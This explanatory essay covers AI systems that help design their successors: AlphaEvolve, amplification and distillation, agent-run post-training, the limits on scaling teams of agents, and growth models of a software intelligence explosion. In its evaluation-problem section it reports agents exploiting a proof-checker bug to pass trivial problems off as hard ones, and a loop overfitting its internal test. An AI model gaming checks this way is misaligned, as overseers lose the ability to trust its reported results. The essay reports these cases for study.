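Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) applies test-and-keep to algorithms that Google uses, including some involved in training its Gemini models. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people set up each search by supplying instructions for the task, starting code and an *evaluator*, which is a program that scores proposed solutions. Gemini models then write variations on the code, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct ones go into a database that the models draw on for their next variations.

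Google DeepMind reported these savings in May 2025:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines continuously recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, on average.
- A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications sped up one important step in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.
- Changes to low-level chip instructions sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, by up to 32.5%.

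Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was regularly using the AlphaEvolve system to help design its next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory in two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

The matrix result is a literal case of an AI helping to build its successor, since Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini models. The effect was small because the improved step was a small part of training. Speeding up that step by 23% saved only 1% of the total time, so the step must have taken up about 5% of it, and making it infinitely fast would save only that 5%. Because the savings from each component are limited by its share of the whole, a system that improves one component at a time has to find many to improve.

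Cutting the cost of a training run leads to a smarter model only if the company spends the savings on more training or more experiments. Google's engineers chose the problems for AlphaEvolve, wrote the evaluators and decided which results to use. AlphaEvolve didn't determine Gemini's overall design or its training data.

### Amplification and distillation

*Amplification and distillation* is the only method here that uses sub-minds to make a successor. As in Ngo's story "One", copies of a model solve a problem together, a single model learns to give the team's answer directly, and copies of that model form the next team.

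Suppose a model can add only two numbers at a time. In the amplification step, a coordinator gives one pair of numbers to each of two copies of the model and has a third copy add the subtotals, so together they can add four numbers. The team answers thousands of such problems. In the distillation step, a training program uses those answers to adjust the model's weights until a single copy can add four numbers on its own.

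In the next round, each copy can add four numbers, so four copies can add sixteen, with a fifth adding up their subtotals. After another round of training, one copy can add sixteen numbers, and a team of seventeen can add 256. If the system distils that team too, one copy can do what would have taken the original model 255 additions. The teams along the way have only three, five and seventeen members.

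Real tasks don't split up as neatly as addition, and real copies make mistakes. Suppose each copy that adds four numbers is wrong 1% of the time. The team of five then gets every step right about 95% of the time. If the next model is only as accurate as that team, the team of seventeen gets every step right only about 43% of the time. Training can average out random errors, but it will reproduce systematic ones, so something has to catch those before the next round.

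*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that people can neither do nor judge unaided, such as making economic policy. A human expert splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The expert does all the work at first, when the model is untrained, but mostly coordinates the copies as the model improves. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers.

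The researchers tested the method on five computing puzzles. In one, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human expert. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

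This showed that the process can be stable, even though the model learns from a team that changes as the model does. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't show that people can split up messy real-world tasks. They also assume that a team can do better than one copy, because otherwise there would be nothing new to distil.

The new model doesn't contain the old team. Training discards the way the team divided the work, and the model may learn to solve the problem quite differently. The method depends on both the sub-minds and the successor. The team gives the successor something better than the present model to learn from, and the successor reproduces the team's ability with little enough computation that it can be used to build a larger team.

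The best-known success of a similar loop is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's initial suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search better. Starting from random play, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in all three games.

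*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares Christiano's method with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Search is AlphaGo Zero's amplification step, although it applies one network to many positions rather than using a team of minds. The source of the learning signal also differs. The rules of Go determine who won, so mistakes eventually lose games. Christiano's method has no such external check, and the goal exists only in how the human splits questions and combines answers. OpenAI described AlphaGo Zero's method as strengthening an existing training signal, and amplification as building one up.

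AlphaZero is strong evidence that repeated distillation can take a system from no skill to superhuman ability when the test is perfect. Its network design and learning algorithm stayed fixed, so in Genewein and colleagues' terms this was purely memetic self-improvement.

A similar process could supply training data for language models. A model uses extra compute to reason about a problem or try it many times, and the next model trains on the best results. In some experiments, models stopped improving or got worse when each was simply trained on the previous one's output, so the extra compute or filtering has to make the data better than what the model would write without that help. Distillation may also fail to preserve a model's goals, and one reader of Christiano's post thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the proposal.

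### Agents that run the training

A more direct approach is to let agents do the work of a training team. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon with a model of 30 billion weights, described in *A-Evolve-Training*. The agents ran the model's *post-training*, the later stages of training that make a text-predicting model good at particular tasks.

Each round used eight identical coding agents. One repeated the standard recipe, to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changing the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edited the code, launched the training runs, fixed failures and reported their results. Another agent summarised the reports, and a *meta agent* used the summary to write instructions for the next round.

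Over four rounds, the system raised its score in a public NVIDIA contest for solving logic puzzles from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87. On June 1, 2026, the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. People didn't intervene between setting it up and submitting the final model.

Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised roles, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation that passed work to each other as a human team would, but this failed. Accidental differences accumulated along with the intended changes, so it became impossible to tell what had caused a better score. The agents also had to reason about data and training together, which specialisation made harder. Identical workers who remembered nothing from earlier rounds did better. This is only one system, but the result counts against having specialised agents cooperate on self-improvement, at least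 with the agents of 2026. It also fits the earlier argument for minds made of copies.

The agents had less freedom than the headline result suggests. People had prepared and checked the training code, the data pipeline and the evaluation, and the meta agent couldn't change its own standing rules. Each round restarted from the same base model, inheriting only a set of instructions and a list of failed approaches from the round before. The four rounds therefore produced better and better recipes for one model, rather than four generations of models. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

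Two other experiments from June 2026 gave different parts of the work to agents. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) let the system revise the diagnostic tools it used to judge its own training runs. It matched or beat set-ups designed by engineers, with the largest gain on long software tasks. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one GPU and ten hours to improve small models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the agent models, the score rose from 12.13 to 19.58 when the agent could follow workflows and rules based on human experience. This large gain depended on know-how that people had written down.

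### How far is this from a whole successor?

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers in China, proposes a five-level scale for systems that redesign themselves. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the AI increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to deal with them. Eventually it makes "meta-improvements", which improve how it improves itself.

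*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) defines a meta-improvement as a change that a system makes to the improvement mechanism itself, such as its objective or its rule for selecting candidates, and keeps for later rounds. The rewritten editors in *Hyperagents* meet this definition, but AlphaEvolve's growing database doesn't, because the search procedure stays the same. A-Evolve-Training arguably made a small meta-improvement when it changed how it selected among versions of the model, though only within rules that it couldn't edit.

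The top level of Yampolskiy's older scale is for systems that improve their own ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concluded in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached that level. The experiments above had produced parts of such a system, but none had produced one that chose its own goal, designed a new network, trained it from scratch and then had the new network carry out the next round.

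Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves was "nonsense". He argued that a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The first two requirements look easier to meet than they once did, since agents have run post-training and AlphaEvolve has contributed to chip designs, although people set up both projects. Exhaustive testing is harder. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, doubted in the same article that there would be a clear last human-built model, because the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility.

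### The evaluation problem

Apart from the Gödel machine, all these methods use a test or a person's judgement to decide what to keep. They improve what the test measures, which may not be what anyone wanted. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of good enough tests the *evaluation problem* and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

The agents in A-Evolve-Training had scores from both an internal test and the contest's public leaderboard, and for two rounds the scores rose together. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by getting better at the test's equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The meta agent then asked the next workers for changes that would help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard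 score reached 0.86.

Shi and colleagues think the system discovered this about its own measurements. That seems fair, but it could do so only because it had a second test and a rule, written by people, to trust the leaderboard. The system also checked the leaderboard after every round, so the final 0.86 is also a score it had been selecting for.

Selection can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't, even if nothing is wrong with the test. Suppose 100 agents, each able to solve half of all possible tasks, take a test of 50 tasks. By luck alone, the top scorer will typically solve about two thirds. A loop that keeps the top scorer will record a large improvement where there was none. Larger tests reduce this error, and the Darwin Gödel Machine retested its leading SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks partly for this reason. Testing on a different kind of task also helps, but researchers often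 skip it. *Who Improves the Robot?* examined the evaluations of seven systems and found that five couldn't establish improvement across tasks.

People still catch many of these problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 designs for *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity. The researchers typically started with a small search, found that results on fresh data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, worked out why, and only then ran a larger search. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that in AI development more widely, people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI isn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

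Capable agents can also exploit a faulty test deliberately. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A self-improvement loop that used this checker to select successors would have favoured agents that cheated.

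Judging whether a new version is better gets harder once systems exceed human ability, because people can no longer supply the right answers or assess the results quickly enough. Genewein and colleagues describe two possible approaches. Developers could automate testing, for instance by having AIs compete against each other, but nobody knows how to turn such contests into a practical measure of general intelligence. Or they could judge systems by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such results are rare, so it might take a long time to tell whether one version was better than the last.

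## How much faster does research go when many copies work on it?

A thousand copies of an AI researcher would do research less than a thousand times as fast as one, because some of the work has to happen in a fixed order and copies working side by side often repeat each other. A simple formula describes each of these limits, and experiments on teams of AI agents give some idea of how much they matter in practice.

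### Work that has to wait

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes what fixed order does to speed. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a research project would take one copy 100 days, and 95 days of that work could be shared among copies. A thousand copies would finish the shared part in a little over two hours, but the rest would still take five days. The whole project would take about 5.1 days, which is 19.6 times as fast. Adding more copies could never make it more than 20 times as fast, because the project would always take at least five days. The first hundred copies provide most of the benefit, making the project 16.8 times as fast.

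The 95% is only an illustration, and Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. A company with a thousand AI researchers would probably start more projects instead of putting them all on one. The law therefore limits how soon a particular result can arrive more than how many results arrive in a year.

### Duplicated effort

Growth economists use a different formula for the total output of research. They assume that new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ, the *parallelisation exponent*. (The next section covers another term in the full equation.) If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, mainly because researchers unknowingly pursue the same ideas or race each other to the same discovery.

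With λ = 0.5, a thousand copies make progress 1,000^0.5 times as fast as one, or about 32 times. With λ = 0.8 the speedup is about 250 times, and with λ = 0.3 it is only about 8 times. Unlike in Amdahl's law, the speedup has no ceiling, but at λ = 0.5 each doubling of the number of copies increases the pace by only about 41%.

A lot depends on λ, but the evidence for its value is thin. Economists can measure how fast research effort grew and how fast technology improved, but from these they can only work out the ratio of λ to another unknown, how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. That fits λ = 1 if ideas get harder to find quickly, and λ = 0.5 if they get harder to find half as quickly. Their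 calculation needs only the ratio, so they don't need to know λ itself.

Even a good estimate for human researchers might not apply to copies of one model. The copies should duplicate more of each other's work because they are so alike, though their fast communication should reduce this.

### More copies, faster copies or smarter copies

A single copy that thought a thousand times as fast would avoid both problems. It would finish the 100-day project in about two and a half hours, including the part that has to happen in order, and there would be no other copies whose work it could duplicate. This assumes that the project is all thinking. If the copy has to train a test model, thinking faster doesn't shorten the training time.

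Adding copies is easier than making each one think faster, because extra chips speed up a single line of thought only up to a point. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. A company with a constant budget could then run four times as many copies every year. If the contribution of its AI workforce grows with the square root of the number of copies (λ = 0.5), that contribution would double each year, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

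A company could also run smarter copies. To compare quality with quantity, Cunningham and colleagues write the effective amount of AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is the copies' capability and K is inference compute, which roughly represents the number of copies. The exponent γ determines how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point multiplies C by about 2.7. They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so using a model that scores one point higher has the same effect as adding 16% to 35% more inference compute.

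That range becomes very wide when the models' scores are further apart. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Compute spent on the newer model does 11 times as much work as the same compute spent on the older one if γ is 0.15, and about 120 times as much if γ is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimate out of date. It relies on 2023 research into trading training compute for inference compute, and combines figures from two studies that used different tasks and model generations.

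Another weakness of the formula is that it implies enough weak copies can replace any smarter one. If a model can't reach some ideas no matter how many copies of it work on them, no single value of γ can describe the trade-off.

### Teams with more to spend

Some of the best-known results for teams of agents come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent makes a plan and typically starts three to five sub-agents, which search at the same time and report back. The lead agent then combines the reports or starts more sub-agents to fill the gaps.

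On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

The team also used far more compute. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, although having several agents is a practical way to do that when the material is too long for one agent to read. The choice of model also mattered a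 lot, since doubling Claude Sonnet 3.7's token budget improved performance less than upgrading to Sonnet 4 did.

In early versions of the system, sub-agents also duplicated each other's work. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Clearer instructions helped, but the lead agent still had to wait for its slowest sub-agent before continuing. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for such teams because it has fewer parts that agents can do independently.

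In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used training, rather than written instructions, to teach a model to manage a team. According to the company's announcement, the model, Kimi K2.5, can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The training updated only the manager and left the sub-agents' weights fixed. Managers tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, which the developers called "serial collapse", so they rewarded managers for starting sub-agents. That reward alone would encourage managers to start useless ones, so the developers also rewarded completed subtasks. They gradually removed both rewards until only success at the main task counted.

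The developers measured speed in *critical steps*, counting the manager's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Suppose the manager takes 2 steps and three sub-agents take 5, 6 and 30. The stage counts as 32 steps, and a fourth sub-agent helps only if it takes over some of the 30-step job. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a similar measure for research agents and also points out that unbalanced work limits the speedup.

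Kimi's developer reports that on broad searches, its swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. If all 100 sub-agents were working during the fastest run, Amdahl's law implies that about 79% of the work was divisible and that no number of sub-agents could make it more than 4.7 times as fast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the published details aren't enough for others to reproduce the training. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as managers, Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't save more time.

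### Comparisons at equal cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computation. Each team member therefore had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on most of its six benchmarks. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they discussed the task as equals, reported to a lead agent, or did both.

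| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, from worst to best design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

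Across all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, but the results varied very widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks into operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used its limited budget on messages about a three-step job.

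Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, because their statistical model explained less than 40% of the variation in performance on new cases, and the command-line and software results came from only 20 tasks each.

When a question has a definite answer, asking one model several times and taking a vote is an alternative to using a team, and it takes fewer resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than votes or single agents with matched resources, and they did no better in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of teamwork, so these figures probably make teams look worse than the whole literature would.

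One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, separates the effects of voting and debate particularly clearly. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote on five agents' answers before they debated the question was right 74.7% of the time, but after debating, the agents reached only 71.5%.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. Given the same budget of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams. They argue that a message between agents can lose information but can't add any, so one agent that makes full use of everything it has read should do at least as well as a team. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent uses its material poorly, for example because there is too much of it.

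An experiment in *PACE* shows how much worse a team can do when each agent sees only part of the evidence. Five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion weights, debated which of four candidates to choose. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, while one copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Much stronger models existed by late 2026, so the size of this gap is a poor guide to what they could do.

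### When sharing discoveries pays

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can improve accuracy if the agents have different information, if an outside check can separate good changes from bad ones, or if different models make different mistakes. Research can meet the first two conditions, because agents that run different experiments learn different things, and a test can sometimes show which result is better.

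In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared folder, with no manager and no assigned roles. Each agent had to claim a different approach, record its results where the others could read them, and adopt another agent's approach only if it had clearly done better.

One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 8.0% of their attempts, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working separately. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents. Matching its results would have taken 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. On one game, a single agent never succeeded in 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. This is good evidence that a group can do better than the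 best of many separate attempts, at least when the others can build on one agent's breakthrough.

However, the gains came mostly from a few games. With small budgets, the separate agents did better because the teams used too much of their effort on coordination. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, pairs of communicating agents didn't outperform the better of two separate ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't reliably tell which of two unfinished solutions was better. They also note that newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3. On these games, a better model has helped far more than four extra copies of an older one did.

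Agents can also learn to cooperate. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four small models, rewarding the whole team when any member succeeded. When searching for the exit of a branching maze, agents that could send messages repeated each other's exploration about half as much as those that couldn't. Teams of six succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six separately trained agents with the same token allowance. This advantage shrank in the largest groups, because separate agents then nearly always found the exit too. The results suggest that λ isn't fixed for a group of copies, since better communication can reduce the duplication it measures.

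In the other task, each agent held one number and some agent had to collect them all. Trained teams of four succeeded 93% of the time, but groups of sixteen struggled. Jha and colleagues explain that if each number has a 95% chance of reaching an agent and being recorded correctly, that agent gets all the numbers from three teammates 86% of the time, but from fifteen teammates only 46% of the time. A larger group therefore needs more reliable communication to pool everyone's information, whereas a search can succeed as soon as one member finds the answer.

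The best team size depends on the work. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This result and the results for teams of five are only weak evidence of how a thousand copies would perform.

### What sub-minds add to redesign

Parts of AI research resemble the tasks where teams succeed. Agents can test many changes at once, and a score often shows which change worked, as in the post-training contest where eight identical agents shared each round. In the experiment by Park and colleagues that most resembles this work, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best from agents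 working separately and 2,461 for the best known human-written program.

Copies help much less with steps that have to happen in order. Someone has to decide what the last results mean before choosing what to try next, and each successor has to exist before it can design another. Suppose a company takes four months to produce each new version, two for research and two for the final training run. If the length of that run depends only on the chips, even unlimited sub-minds could at most halve the cycle. Research that needs many trial runs also competes for chips, and adding sub-minds doesn't increase the supply.

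A faster mind would also finish the sequential parts of the research sooner, and a smarter one might find a design that trains in half the time, whereas adding copies can't shorten training. But a company may not know how to build a faster or smarter mind, while it can start a thousand copies of the one it has as soon as it has the chips. The copies mainly let it try more approaches before the next version is due.

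Sub-minds could also make the successor smarter through the cycle of amplification and distillation, by producing better answers for it to train on. When every agent would read the same material, the comparisons at equal compute suggest that a vote among separate attempts or one longer chain of reasoning usually works at least as well as a communicating team. A team is most likely to be worth the compute when its members can make different discoveries and check them.

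## Under what conditions would each improvement speed up the next?

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, calculated what would happen to computing if machines could do the research that improves it. His paper, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with a research community of constant size that raises the computing power a dollar can buy by a constant percentage each year. Solomonoff then supposed that people spend a fixed sum every year on machines that can do this research. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more research, so the yearly percentage rises. In his equations, computing power becomes infinite within a finite number of years, at a date he called the "infinity point". His paper was the first to derive infinite growth in finite time from machines that do AI research.

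The result depends heavily on assuming that a community of a given size can keep improving computers by the same percentage forever. Research usually gets harder as the easier ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily. So when an AI improves its successor, the next round starts with a better researcher but a harder problem.

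In 2013, Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. If every 100 splits cause 99 more, the reaction fades to almost nothing after a thousand generations. If they cause 101 more, the reaction looks nearly identical at the start but is about 20,000 times as strong after a thousand generations.

### The growth equation

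The growth economists' formula from the previous section becomes a full equation once it includes the growing difficulty of the problems:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. (The equation omits a constant that only sets the units.) The exponent λ again allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

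growth rate = L^λ / A^β

Suppose β is 0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers can raise it at only 71% of the previous percentage rate. To keep the rate steady, L^λ has to grow by 41%, which takes 41% more researchers if λ is 1, or twice as many if λ is 0.5.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a loop in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β).

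If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, without any additional chips or people. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, although efficiency keeps rising. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as a ratio:

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, the *returns to software research* (r), is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough efficiency to double effort again.

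This model of how AIs redesign their successors treats sub-minds only as labour, so it would also apply without them. The equation would work equally well for a thousand copies inside one host system, a thousand separate AI employees, or one mind that thinks faster with every improvement, though λ would be close to 1 for the single mind.

### How the doublings add up

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over the research takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for three values of λ.

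| λ | r | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 11 months | 7.0 years | no finite total |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

At λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 6 / (1 − 0.933) months, or about 7.5 years. At λ = 1, they take less than two years.

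Growth can be very fast even when r is below 1. In the first row, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in seven years, although every doubling takes longer than the last. A company would have trouble telling whether it was in the first row or the second, because the third doubling takes 6.9 months in the first and 5.2 months in the second. Efficiency is hard enough to measure that a difference of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed.

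An r just above 1 can also mean very slow acceleration. With β still at 0.5 and r at 1.07, each doubling takes only 2.4% less time than the one before, and all the doublings together take about 21 years. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last when β is 0.5, but 13% less when β is 1. We can estimate only the ratio from past growth rates, so even a perfect measurement of r would leave the speed of an explosion uncertain.

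### Why the infinity is not real

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given capability. Infinite efficiency would mean training a model with no computation, which is impossible. The equation must therefore stop being accurate before efficiency becomes infinite.

It would probably fail much earlier. In the fastest case above, the fortieth doubling would take about 20 seconds, and by then efficiency would have risen a trillionfold. The AI researchers would have to find an improvement, test it and put it to use in that time. This is possible in the equation because every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train and check a successor before using it.

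*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay. Its model has a *reproduction number*, similar to the average number of new splits each split causes in a chain reaction. It equals how strongly a gain in capability raises research productivity, times the fraction of the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, divided by how quickly research gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest growth model, the reproduction number equals r.

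The delay limits how fast gains can grow. Suppose the reproduction number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to make further research better. If a discovery puts a company slightly ahead of its expected course, that lead can at most double every six months, however quickly the company does the rest of its research. Faster growth would require a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number.

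Burtsev also includes a limit on what a given style of research can discover. As progress approaches this limit, research gets harder so quickly that the reproduction number falls below 1 again. An explosion could therefore run for a while and then stop until a new kind of architecture or training method raised the limit.

Burtsev compared scenarios with different strengths of feedback. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach human level and another 72 years to reach a much higher level. Weak feedback shortens the second stretch to 53 years, even though the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout. The second stretch takes 12 years if the number rises slightly above 1 for a time, and less than six months if feedback is very strong. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, the position of the limit or the two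 capability levels, and Burtsev had to choose them. In the model, more spending or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone isn't evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

### Estimates of r from past research

Economists can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, then L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. It follows that

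r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

where both rates are logarithmic, so that doublings are compared with doublings. For example, if efficiency doubled twice in the time research effort doubled once, r would be 2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates and adds a new one. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research inputs grew. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates for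 language models and computer vision.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
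| Tadepalli | Recent language models and AI company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is moderate evidence that fully automating research would lead to acceleration, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The only central estimate below 1 is for chess, a field where researchers can measure performance unusually well.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how large and how fast an explosion would be. This depends on r, on how much AI would speed up software research when it took over the work, and on how far software could improve before reaching its limits. In their model, r falls as software approaches those limits, so growth eventually slows. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress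 here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of growing hardware. Their most likely outcome is thus a burst of several years' progress.

All these estimates come from a period when companies were adding chips as well as people. If part of the past progress came from running more experiments, counting only researchers makes research look too productive. A summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article uses figures from AI companies to put annual growth, in logarithmic terms, at about 1.1 for efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for research compute. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r of about 1.3. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, total effort grew by about 1.15 a year, and r falls to roughly 0.96.

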